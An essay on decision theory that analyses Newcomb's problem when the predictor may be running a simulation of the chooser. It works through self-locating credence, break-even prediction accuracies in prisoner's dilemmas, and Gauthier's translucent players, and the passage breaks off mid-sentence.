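If a predictor can be almost perfect only by running a copy of your mind in front of copies of the boxes, you can't be sure you aren't the copy. How likely you are to be predicted then depends partly on how likely you are to be the simulation. This matters most to causal decision theorists, who have so far had no reason to take one box at any value of r.

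### Why near-perfect prediction might need a copy of you

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) points out that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an odd number of letters. A predictor that can reliably predict your choice must therefore know about the friend, and about any other memory or mood you might have used. He calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about you, so he sees no practical difference between such a predictor and a second copy of you.

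Neal argues from similar cases that only simulation could make prediction nearly perfect. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. Nobody in the predictor's records has a brain that matches yours in such detail, so the predictor would have to simulate both your thoughts and the room you are sitting in.

Simulating a person accurately enough to predict their choice may be impossible. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown physical state exactly, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy of a brain would make the same choices. Neal suspects that a good simulation could be conscious and still choose differently from some of the people it copied. He notes that an AI on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy and run in advance, but he doubts that the right choice for an AI is necessarily right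 for a human.

A predictor may also be able to forecast your choice without simulating all of you. When Aaronson first set out his argument on his blog, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a reader objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that you could make that choice depend on any other part. The reader later added that if the argument became famous, a predictor could just check whether you knew and accepted it. *Notes on can you control the past* describes a weaker predictor called Omicron, which can't foresee what you would draw but can easily tell whether you will one-box. Omicron may need to reproduce how you solve a simple problem, but not a whole person with your experiences.

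Aaronson's reply works for people who decide by stray memories. Suppose a simple predictor is right about them half the time and always right about everyone else. It can be 95 percent accurate even if they make up a tenth of its players, but it can be 99.99 percent accurate only if they make up no more than one in 5,000. So near-perfect accuracy with all sorts of people would suggest simulation in a way that 95 percent accuracy would not.

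### Choosing when you might be the copy

In Neal's version, the predictor always runs one simulation of you and fills the opaque box if the simulated chooser takes only that box. The two choosers have the same thoughts, so your self-locating credence, which is your degree of belief about which of them you are, should be 0.5 for each. If you are the real chooser, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Assuming you want the real chooser to have the money either way, causal decision theory favours one box by

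0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

Evidential decision theory also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 × r. When r is close to 1, this is about twice the causal margin, because evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence that the other chooser will do the same. With Lewis's payoffs, the causal calculation also favours cooperating with a conditional cooperator that simulates you.

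The simulation chooses first, then the predictor fills the box, and then the real person chooses, so no choice affects an earlier event. A reader of the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that causal decision theory does not let a choice affect an earlier one, but the argument doesn't require this. The chooser can also reason about causes without knowing where she is in the sequence. Another reply compared her to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

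The assumption about what the simulation wants is more doubtful, and the post calls it a possible failure point. The simulation will probably stop running soon after it chooses, and it can't spend anything. If you would care only about yourself as the simulation, you should choose as though you were real, and the two theories disagree again. Neal finds such indifference to the real person bizarre, since the simulation thinks almost exactly as you do and can never be sure that it isn't you. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so anyone indifferent to a near-duplicate would struggle to explain why they care about their own future.

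If you have even odds of being the simulation, you should take one box as long as you would, as the simulation, value each dollar the real chooser gets at more than a tenth of a cent. This holds even if you aren't convinced that a duplicate is as close to you as your future self.

### A predictor that simulates you half the time

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a less accurate predictor, which tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates you and fills the opaque box only if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, it fills the box at random. It is therefore right 75 percent of the time. If you could commit in advance, one-boxing would be worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000.

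Once you are looking at the boxes, you have to work out how likely you are to be the simulation. There is one chooser if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. The two main rules for self-locating credence give different answers.

- **Halfing.** You were going to face the boxes at least once however the coin landed, so finding yourself there tells you nothing about the coin. Your credence in tails stays at 1/2. Dividing it equally between the two choosers in that case gives a 1/4 chance that you are the simulation.
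- **Thirding.** You weight each position by how many choosers you expect to be in it. On average there is half a real chooser after heads, half a real chooser after tails and half a simulated one. The three positions are equally likely, so the chance that you are the simulation is 1/3.

The names come from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. In a case that Aaronson adapts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, you wake in a white room after an experimenter has tossed a fair coin. On heads she made a thousand copies of you, each in an identical white room, and on tails she made none. Under thirding, you should be 1,000 to 1 confident of heads just because heads produces more of you. The other rule keeps the odds even. But if 999 of the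 thousand rooms are blue instead, that rule implies that waking in the white one should make you about 1,000 to 1 confident of tails, since after heads you would almost certainly have woken in a blue room.

With the 75 percent predictor, causal decision theory recommends taking one box under either rule. The advantage of one-boxing is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250 under halfing, and 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, under thirding. The rules recommend different choices only if simulation is rare. Let s be the probability that the predictor simulates you.

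| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that you are the simulation | s/2 | s/(1 + s) |
| The same when s = 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One-boxing pays if s is above | about 0.002 | 0.001 |

The thirding threshold matches the best policy chosen in advance. The predictor's accuracy is (1 + s)/2, so committing to one box is better by 1,000,000s − 1,000 dollars on average. This is positive when s is above 0.001, which corresponds to the break-even accuracy of 0.5005. The causal advantage under thirding is the same amount divided by 1 + s, the average number of choosers, so it always has the same sign. Halfing gives a different answer between the two thresholds. At s = 0.0015, committing to one box would gain you $500 on average, but a causal decision theorist who uses halfing takes both.

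This mismatch depends on how the predictor makes its mistakes. Neal mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. Suppose the predictor always simulates you, but the assistant reverses its instructions a quarter of the time. The predictor's accuracy is still 75 percent, but there are always two choosers, so both rules give a 1/2 chance that you are the simulation. Both also match the best advance policy. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* includes a case with two simulations, where both rules give a 2/3 chance that you are simulated. So even if you know that a predictor is right 75 percent of the time, your credence that you are its simulation could reasonably be 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2.

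### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and follow the majority. Neal works out what you should do if there are three and you can randomise. Let p be the probability with which each chooser, real or simulated, takes one box, and suppose they randomise independently. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

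q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real chooser's average winnings are 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). These are highest when 6p(1 − p) = 0.001, which gives p ≈ 0.99983. You should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times.

This works because the other simulations outvote a single one that takes both boxes, while the real chooser gains $1,000 by taking both. The average gain over always taking one box is only eight cents. If the opaque box held $10,000 instead of $1,000,000, the best p would be about 0.983 and the gain about $8.40.

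You reach the same answer without knowing which chooser you are. There is a 1/4 chance that you are real, and then one-boxing costs you $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance that you are a simulation, and then your choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain and loss from one-boxing balance at p ≈ 0.99983. If p is slightly higher, two-boxing looks better, and if it is slightly lower, one-boxing does. Neal takes this to refute the idea that you and your simulations are one person who must always make the same choice.

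The same equation also allows a much worse outcome, so causal reasoning can lead to a bad policy as well as the best one. If you are certain that all the other choosers will take both boxes, p is 0 and your single vote can't change the majority. Causal decision theory then recommends taking both, and the real chooser gets $1,000. This outcome is fragile with $1 million at stake, since one-boxing looks better once p is above about 0.00017.

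### Where the match with the best advance policy fails

Cooper and colleagues prove that the best advance policy is always compatible with causal decision theory with thirding if the forecast depends smoothly on your probabilities of choosing each option and the choosers randomise independently. The "best" policy here is the one with the highest expected payoff given that you follow it, which is an evidential standard. A causal decision theorist committing herself as an adult would still commit to taking two boxes if the predictor had relied on her DNA at birth.

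Their example of a problem with several approved policies is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses on two wakings, with no memory of the first, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 5 if she alone defects, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. On each waking, Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under thirding Dorothea is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation.

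| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Causal decision theory permits all three policies in the table, although the middle one is the worst of all her possible policies. If she adjusts her credence gradually, she will move away from 0.36, ending at 0.88 if she starts above it and at 0 if she starts below it.

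If the forecast doesn't depend smoothly on your probabilities, causal decision theory may reject the best policy. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that you will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow it, the wine is safe, and if you are the real chooser, you would gain by drinking it. If you are the simulation, your choice makes no difference, because the real you won't drink. So causal decision theory recommends drinking if there is any chance that you are real. Cooper and colleagues prove that no rule for self-locating credence can fix this unless it rules out your being the real chooser or gives credence to situations that can't arise.

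The other condition matters too. Suppose you can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor simulates you and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor picks a box at random. If you and your simulation can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If your coin always matches the simulation's, any box you take will be empty, and the best policy is to take neither. But if you expect to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding $3, so under causal decision theory you should take one.

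### Simulations without experience, and the definition of the problem

Neal's argument assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the way a mind does is conscious. If that view is false, the simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but feels nothing. You would then know from your own experience that you weren't the simulation. Neal thinks you should in that case treat the forecast like one based on categories of people, and take both boxes. The zombie would reason the same way, conclude that it was real and take both boxes too, so you would get only $1,000.

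But you would need to be very confident about this. Let s now be the probability that a simulation has experiences, and suppose the predictor always runs one. The thresholds in the earlier table still apply. If you are 99 percent sure that the simulation is a zombie, s is 0.01, and you should still take one box under either rule. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes the same general point, that a small chance of being the simulation is enough reason to one-box when doing so could multiply the payoff by 1,000.

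Another objection is that if you might be the simulation, you no longer face Newcomb's problem. In the original, you know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but you can't know that if you might be the simulation. Neal accepts that one could exclude the case for this reason, but says that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible. If we allow the case, both theories recommend one box, so it can't help us choose between them. Either way, he thinks evidential decision theorists can't draw support from how attractive one-boxing seems when the predictor is almost never wrong.

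That conclusion requires both that only a simulation could be so accurate and that the simulation would be conscious. If a zombie or something like Omicron could predict nearly everyone, you could know you were the real chooser even if r were 0.9999, and the two theories would still disagree.

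## Game theory: how likely prediction must be before cooperation pays

Someone who knows she isn't a simulation can still have an evidential reason to cooperate with a conditional cooperator if r is high enough. The break-even accuracy was 0.5005 with Newcomb's sums, but few real choices offer a benefit a thousand times larger than what one gives up. With more ordinary payoffs, the other player has to predict her much better than chance for her to have this reason.

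### Costs, benefits and the break-even accuracy

Suppose you can give up an amount c to give the other player a larger amount b, and the other player can do the same for you. Two cooperators each gain b − c, and two defectors gain nothing. If only one of you cooperates, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. Defecting leaves you better off by c whatever the other player does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

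A conditional cooperator gives you b whenever it forecasts that you will cooperate. If r is the same for both acts, your expected payoffs are

cooperating = rb − c

defecting = (1 − r)b.

Cooperating is worth more when (2r − 1)b is greater than c, which means

r > 1/2 + c/(2b).

In Newcomb's problem, c is the $1,000 you leave behind and b is the $1 million, so c/b is 0.001 and the formula gives 0.5005 again. As c approaches b, the break-even accuracy approaches 1.

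| c/b | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

Lewis accepted that some dilemmas do not meet the threshold. The other player may be too unlike you, you may both tend to choose at random, or what you give up by cooperating may be too large a share of what you gain if the other player cooperates. Defecting is then rational under both evidential and causal decision theory.

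Another common version of the dilemma pays 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Against a conditional cooperator,

cooperating = 3r

defecting = 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r,

so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 0.714. You can also get this figure from odds. When the forecast is right, cooperating pays 2 more than defecting (3 instead of 1). When it is wrong, cooperating pays 5 less (0 instead of 5). You therefore need odds of better than 5 to 2 that the forecast is right.

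The same method works for any payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels them T, R, P and S, from best to worst, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. The break-even accuracy is (T − S) divided by the sum of (T − S) and (R − P). It is always above one half in a prisoner's dilemma, because T − S is larger than R − P. In the textbook case with sentences of zero, one, five and eight years, silence saves four years if your partner makes the same choice as you and adds eight if your partner makes the opposite choice, so the break-even accuracy is 2/3.

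### When the other player reads one choice better than the other

If r differs between the two acts, write r₁ for its value if you cooperate and r₂ for its value if you defect. A conditional cooperator then cooperates with probability r₁ if you cooperate and 1 − r₂ if you defect. With a fixed cost and benefit, evidential decision theory favours cooperating when

r₁ − (1 − r₂) > c/b.

Cooperating pays only if the other player's chance of cooperating is more than c/b higher when you cooperate than when you defect. It doesn't matter whether both chances are high or both are low.

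Neal gives an example in which this is hard to accept. A predictor is right about only 20 percent of one-boxers but 90 percent of two-boxers. Your chance of finding the million is therefore 0.2 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both, a difference a hundred times the minimum needed to favor one-boxing. One-boxing has an expected value of $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000. But by one-boxing you would give up a certain $1,000 while believing that the other box is probably empty. Neal doubts that every supporter of evidential decision theory would do this, and suspects that more of them would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with the same probabilities.

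With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the difference between the two chances isn't enough to settle the matter, because cooperating costs you 2 if the other player cooperates and only 1 if it defects. The condition becomes

3r₁ > 1 + 4(1 − r₂).

If the other player never cooperates with defectors, cooperating is better as long as r₁ is above 1/3. If it cooperates with more than half of them, defecting is better even if it is certain to cooperate with you. Averaging r₁ and r₂, as Lewis does, can therefore give the wrong answer. If r₁ is 0.4 and r₂ is 1, the average is 0.7, below the 5/7 threshold, but cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1. If r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0.45, the average is 0.725, above the threshold, but cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 3.2.

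### A perfect reader who ignores the forecast

All of this assumes that the other player acts on its forecast. If it predicts you perfectly and defects anyway, your credence of being predicted is 1, but cooperating gains you nothing. The same is true if it predicts you perfectly and always cooperates, because you would get its help even if you defected.

To allow for this, let u be the chance that the other player cooperates after forecasting that you will, and assume that it always defects after forecasting that you will defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0,

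cooperating = 3ur

defecting = 1 + 4u(1 − r),

and cooperating is better when r is above (4 + 1/u)/7.

| Chance that it cooperates after forecasting cooperation (u) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.857 |
| 1/3 | 1 |

A credence of 0.8 that you will be predicted is enough to justify cooperating if you are sure the other player will respond in kind, but not if you think the chance of that is only 50%. A selfish player has no reason to do so, since it does better by defecting whatever it predicts.

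David Hume's example of two farmers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that better information doesn't solve this problem. One farmer's corn ripens a day before the other's, and each needs the other's help with the harvest.

Two farmers each need the other's help with the harvest, and one farmer's corn ripens a day before the other's. The first farmer knows whether his neighbour helped him before he decides whether to help in return, so he needs no forecast. He still does better by staying at home the next day. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests. If the neighbour could rely on him to return the favour, even causal decision theory would recommend helping him, because the help would cause him to return it. When a forecast is made before you choose, your choice can't influence it in this way.

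The encyclopedia also describes a more demanding strategy, which the philosopher Peter Danielson calls reciprocal cooperation. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if you would cooperate in response to its cooperation and defect in response to its defection. It therefore defects against people who would cooperate with everybody, whereas a conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate. Against a reciprocal cooperator, you need a credence about how it reads your whole strategy, which you can't get from r alone.

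### Uncertain and imprecise values of r

You may not know how good the other player is at reading people. Suppose there is an even chance that it is a perfect reader and an even chance that it is a guesser, who tosses a coin to make its forecast and then acts on it. Your credence of being predicted is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

which is above 0.714. Cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting 2. You can use the average in this way as long as your own choice is no evidence about which kind of player you are facing. Cooperating remains better as long as the chance of a perfect reader is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

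The kind of mistake the guesser makes also matters. If it correctly forecasts every defection but only half of cooperative choices, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5 and defecting has 1. If it correctly forecasts every cooperative choice but only half of defections, both have an expected payoff of 3. The average of r₁ and r₂ is 0.75 in both cases, as it is when the guesser is 75% accurate about each choice. Your reason to cooperate is strongest in the first case, because you can't exploit the guesser by defecting.

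If you know only that r lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, you can't calculate a single expected value for each option. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Evidential decision theory therefore can't settle the choice without a further assumption. Treating every value in the range as equally likely gives an average of 0.75, which favours cooperating, but that assumption doesn't come from your evidence.

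Cautious rules also conflict here. Cooperating has the higher worst-case expected payoff, 1.8 against 1.4, but under maximin, which compares the worst payoffs you could actually receive, defecting wins by 1 to 0. With Newcomb's payoffs, the imprecision would not weaken the evidential case, because every value between 0.6 and 0.9 is well above break-even.

For the same reason, private knowledge matters more in this game than in Newcomb's problem. In Neal's statistical model, the predictor has a stated accuracy of 0.7, but r is about 0.735 for players with a common trait it can't observe and 0.562 for players without it. Both values favour one-boxing. If a conditional cooperator predicted players in the same way, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, only players with the trait should cooperate.

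| r | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.735 | 2.205 | 2.060 |
| 0.700 | 2.100 | 2.200 |
| 0.562 | 1.686 | 2.752 |

Someone who took the stated accuracy at face value would defect. The case for cooperating at 0.735 is also weak, and a slightly different prior could make defecting the better choice.

### Are the two problems one?

These calculations treat the prisoner's dilemma as a version of Newcomb's problem. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, called it a "symmetricized" version, which assumes that both players' choices can be predicted. He thought this assumption offered a way out of the dilemma if one prisoner is the leader and the other the follower, and he discussed its relevance to arms races.

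Lewis also held that the two problems were one, but he thought you should defect in both. On his account, Newcomb's problem requires only that the million depend on a process that your choice can't affect and whose result could support a prediction that you will decline the thousand. The process may take place before, during or after your choice. Putting a replica of you in the same situation is one such process, and your fellow prisoner is a replica of you, though perhaps a poor one.

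Bermúdez objected in 2013 that your fellow prisoner can act as the predictor only if you are both highly confident that you think alike. You would then consider it practically impossible for one of you to cooperate while the other defects. But a prisoner's dilemma requires all four outcomes to be real possibilities, so in his view you would no longer be in one.

The objection has some force against perfect twins, but Lewis's argument doesn't require them. At an r of 0.51, which is enough with his payoffs, you still think there is a 49 percent chance that the two of you will choose differently. Even at an r of 5/7, the chance is 2 in 7. Céspedes (2013) likewise defends Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* and finds Bermúdez's argument unsound. Bermúdez has also argued that players in a strategic game by definition know nothing about each other's choices, whereas Newcomb's problem requires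 a link between choice and prediction. Neal considers this a dispute about terminology, which doesn't settle what either prisoner should do.

Sobel seems right to make the narrower claim, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that you will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99 percent sure that the other prisoner will too. You are then about 98 percent sure that your choices will match. But if you suppose that you cooperate, you should still expect him to defect, so r₁ is 0.01 and r₂ is 0.99. Their average is 0.5, and you have no evidential reason to cooperate.

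For r to be higher, your choice has to tell you something about his. According to the tickle defence, it doesn't, because you already know your own inclinations. Ahmed's answer, which Neal quotes, is that the two of you may share a way of deliberating whose outcome depends partly on chance. Even if you know all your beliefs and desires, you may then not know what you will choose until you have decided.

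### The causal reply

Causal decision theorists accept these calculations of r but deny that they give you a reason to cooperate. As in Newcomb's problem, they hold fixed your credence q that the other player will cooperate. If cooperating has a fixed cost c and a fixed benefit, defecting is then always better by c. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, a gap that grows as you become more confident that the other player will cooperate.

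This reply applies to a single play. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) uses the difference between single and repeated play to explain why both answers to Newcomb's problem are attractive. It argues that you should take both boxes if you play once, but only one box if you will play indefinitely many times. One-boxers would then be applying an intuition that is sound for repeated play to a single play. That may explain some people's choices, but it isn't an argument against an evidential decision theorist who knows she will play only once and still counts her act as evidence.

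The reply also assumes that you care only about your own payoff. With Lewis's payoffs, if you value a dollar for the other prisoner at more than a tenth of a cent for yourself, cooperating is better whatever he does, and you don't need to estimate how likely you are to be predicted. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, you would have to value his gains at more than two-thirds of your own for the same to be true. People who find it obvious that they should cooperate in Lewis's version may be less selfish than the problem requires.

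### The same forecast for everyone

Neal agrees with Lewis that the two decision theories conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks the dilemma more closely resembles his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. In his example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. A change of policy then lets each cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Sue hasn't made a forecast about Alice in particular. Her choice may be some guide to Alice's, but it is just as good a guide to what Mary, a similar embezzler, would do.

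Alice's choice is still evidence about Sue's if Alice doesn't know how often such people cooperate. When she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of the share who do. The size of the change depends on how much she already knows. If her knowledge is equivalent to having seen n people in this situation, half of whom cooperated, Neal's model gives

r = 1/2 + 1/(2n + 2).

| People seen (n) | r | Cooperating pays if c/b is below |
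|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.0099 |

The top row is the same as treating every possible share of cooperators as equally likely. With Lewis's payoffs, evidential decision theory favours cooperating until Alice's knowledge is equivalent to about 1,000 cases. But with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even the top row is below the 0.714 needed to favour cooperating. In this model, belonging to the same population as the other player doesn't give you enough reason to cooperate in this more ordinary game unless you start out expecting people in that population to choose alike.

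Neal's comparison also weakens the argument that cooperators end up richer. Suppose employers pair embezzlers at random from a population in which 60 percent cooperate. Cooperators receive $600,000 on average and defectors $601,000, and this $1,000 difference is the same whatever percentage cooperate.

Cooperators can earn more than defectors on average if there are several groups and people meet only members of their own. Take two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent and 20 percent cooperate. Cooperators then average $680,000 and defectors $321,000, because most cooperators belong to the group where cooperation is common. Neal still recommends defecting, since Alice can't choose her group and would gain $1,000 by defecting in either. An evidential decision theorist can answer that Alice doesn't know which group she is in, and that her choice is evidence about it. This is the original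 disagreement again, but the example makes it easier to see that cooperators earn more because they tend to be grouped with other cooperators.

Neal adds a voting case in which evidential reasoning discourages an apparently cooperative act. You are a conscientious person who supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. You think your decision about whether to vote indicates what other conscientious people will do, but not what anyone else will do. Voting would be bad news for your candidate, so under evidential decision theory you should stay at home. Neal finds this bizarre. A defender could accept the verdict, but would have to concede that the theory favours whichever act is better news, rather than cooperation as such.

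Neal's comparison fits Lewis's prisoners, who make no forecasts, better than it fits a conditional cooperator who studies each person separately. Such a player may cooperate with Alice and defect against Mary, so cooperators can do better than defectors within a single population. When r is 0.8 for both acts and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, people who cooperate with this player average 2.4 and people who defect average 1.8. A causal decision theorist would still defect, but she could no longer point out that defectors always earn more.

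## Game theory: players who may read each other's intentions

A causal decision theorist defects against a conditional cooperator because her choice comes too late to affect the forecast. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that she should consider the earlier choice of which disposition to have. If other people can partly see her disposition, becoming cooperative causes some of them to cooperate with her, and she can count that as a reason to do it even under causal decision theory.

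### Gauthier's two dispositions

Gauthier imagines a population whose members play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each has one of two dispositions. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she recognises as another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most, so in this game he always defects. I will call them cooperators and exploiters.

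Gauthier's players are translucent, which means that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Three quantities describe how well this works:

- p is the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a cooperator who meets an exploiter mistakes him for a cooperator and loses out to him. (This is not the q of earlier sections, which was a credence about the forecast.)
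- r* is the share of cooperators in the population.

In Gauthier's example, exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation pays 2/3 each, mutual defection pays 1/3 each, and a cooperator who meets a successful exploiter gets 0. Everyone can therefore count on 1/3 unless somebody cooperates. A cooperator gains another 1/3 when she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when an exploiter fools her. An exploiter gains 2/3 when he fools a cooperator. On average they receive

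cooperator = 1/3 + r\*p/3 − (1 − r\*)q/3

exploiter = 1/3 + 2r\*q/3.

The cooperator does better when r\*p − (1 − r\*)q is greater than 2r\*q. Moving the q terms to one side gives r\*p > (r\* + 1)q, or

p/q > (r\* + 1)/r\*.

| Share of cooperators (r\*) | p/q must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 11 |

For other payoffs between 0 and 1, write R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. The condition becomes

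p/q > (1 − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r\*)P/[r\*(R − P)],

which reduces to the simpler formula when R is 2/3 and P is 1/3.

Suppose half the population are cooperators, who cooperate with each other two-thirds of the time (p) and are exploited in one out of five encounters with an exploiter (q). Then p/q is 3.33, just above the required 3, and cooperators average 0.411 against the exploiters' 0.400. With the same p and q, cooperators do worse than exploiters if their share of the population falls below 3/7, or about 43 percent.

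If nobody could tell the two types apart, p and q would be equal and exploiting would always do better. Reading people slightly better than chance doesn't help much either, because p has to be more than twice q even when nearly everyone cooperates. Gauthier's condition is still less demanding than the one for a one-way predictor, which requires p − q to be above 1/2 with these payoffs. If p is 0.3, q is 0.1 and everyone else is a cooperator, only Gauthier's condition holds. His cooperator defects when she doesn't recognise the other player as a cooperator, so she seldom cooperates without getting cooperation in return.

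### Why a rational player might still exploit

To apply the formula to yourself, you have to know your own p and q, and q depends on both how well you spot exploiters and how well you would hide if you were one. If you would fool cooperators 25 percent of the time instead of 20, with the example's other figures unchanged, exploiting would earn you 0.417 on average, while cooperating would still earn 0.411. A small mistake about how honest you look could therefore lead you to choose the wrong disposition. You may also have little evidence of how honest you look, especially if you have always been a cooperator and have never tried to fool anyone.

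You might also learn to pass as a cooperator. In this example, you would do better as an exploiter once you could fool cooperators more than about 23 percent of the time. If others learned to do this too and q rose above 0.222 for everyone, the average member of the population would no longer do better by cooperating. Gauthier replies that cooperators have a reason to get better at spotting exploiters. That seems right, but whether p/q stays high enough depends on which skill improves faster.

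Another difficulty is that once you have become a cooperator, you can still gain by defecting. If another cooperator has recognised you and is about to cooperate, defecting gets you 1 instead of 2/3. Gauthier thinks that if it was rational to adopt the disposition to cooperate, it is also rational to act on it. Derek Parfit rejected this inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens your family to make you open a safe, and you take a drug that makes you so irrational that threats no longer work on you. It is rational to take the drug even though what you do under its influence is irrational.

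The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect you to carry out a visible intention if you would gain by ignoring it. Gauthier's argument works best if adopting the disposition leaves you unable to defect against someone you recognise. You then commit yourself before the other player reads you, and causal decision theory can recommend doing so. If you can still defect, the other player has to predict your final choice, and knowing your disposition may not be enough.

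Gauthier also holds other people's dispositions fixed while you choose yours. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 2020) examines two arguments that Gauthier compares for fully transparent players. Gauthier rejects the argument for exploiting, which is that you do best by defecting against people who are going to cooperate. He accepts the argument for cooperating, which is that if you were an exploiter, others would see it and wouldn't cooperate.

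Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of people following simple rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r\* depends on what they choose. With p at 2/3 and q at 1/5, you should cooperate if you expect more than 3/7 of the others to cooperate, and exploit if you expect fewer. Two equally rational populations could therefore end up with everyone cooperating in one and everyone exploiting in the other.

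Franssen also adds accidental exploitation to the model, which can happen when one cooperator recognises another who fails to recognise her. In the example, this makes cooperating look better. Suppose each cooperator recognises the other independently with probability a, so that p is a². In a one-sided meeting, one gets 1 and the other gets 0, for an average of 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 each gets from mutual defection. A meeting of two cooperators is then worth 1/3 + a/3 to each on average, and a replaces p in the condition. If a is 0.8, Gauthier's formula uses 0.64 when it should use 0.8.

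### Believing that others would notice

People may also read a particular decision while you are still making it. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Each firm discusses its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose suing gains a firm 5, being sued costs it 100, and there is a 10 percent chance of a leak. If a firm expects the other to sue only if it hears of a planned lawsuit, then planning to sue gains the firm 5 but exposes it to an average loss of 10 from being sued in return, so it shouldn't sue. Halpern and Pass suggest that two countries might likewise both benefit from spying on each other.

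In standard game theory, you hold the other players' moves fixed when you compare your options. Halpern and Pass let your beliefs about those moves differ for each option, and count your choice as rational if it is best given those beliefs. These beliefs resemble r₁ and r₂, but they are about what would happen if you switched options, so a causal decision theorist can use them too.

Rationality alone then rules out very little. It excludes an option regardless of the player's beliefs only if the option's best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other option. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating can yield as much as 3 and defecting as little as 1, so both remain possible.

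In some other games, the same test leaves each player only one choice. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the lower number, and whoever announced the higher one receives an extra 0.5. A player who announces 1 can't receive more than 1, while a player who announces any other number receives at least 1.5. Once both players rule out 1, they can rule out 2 for the same reason, and so on until only k remains.

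Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use two probabilities to describe a person who intends to cooperate. She thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β if she carries out her intention. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other player would notice with probability α and defect as well. If cooperating costs her c and gives the other player b, her expected payoffs are

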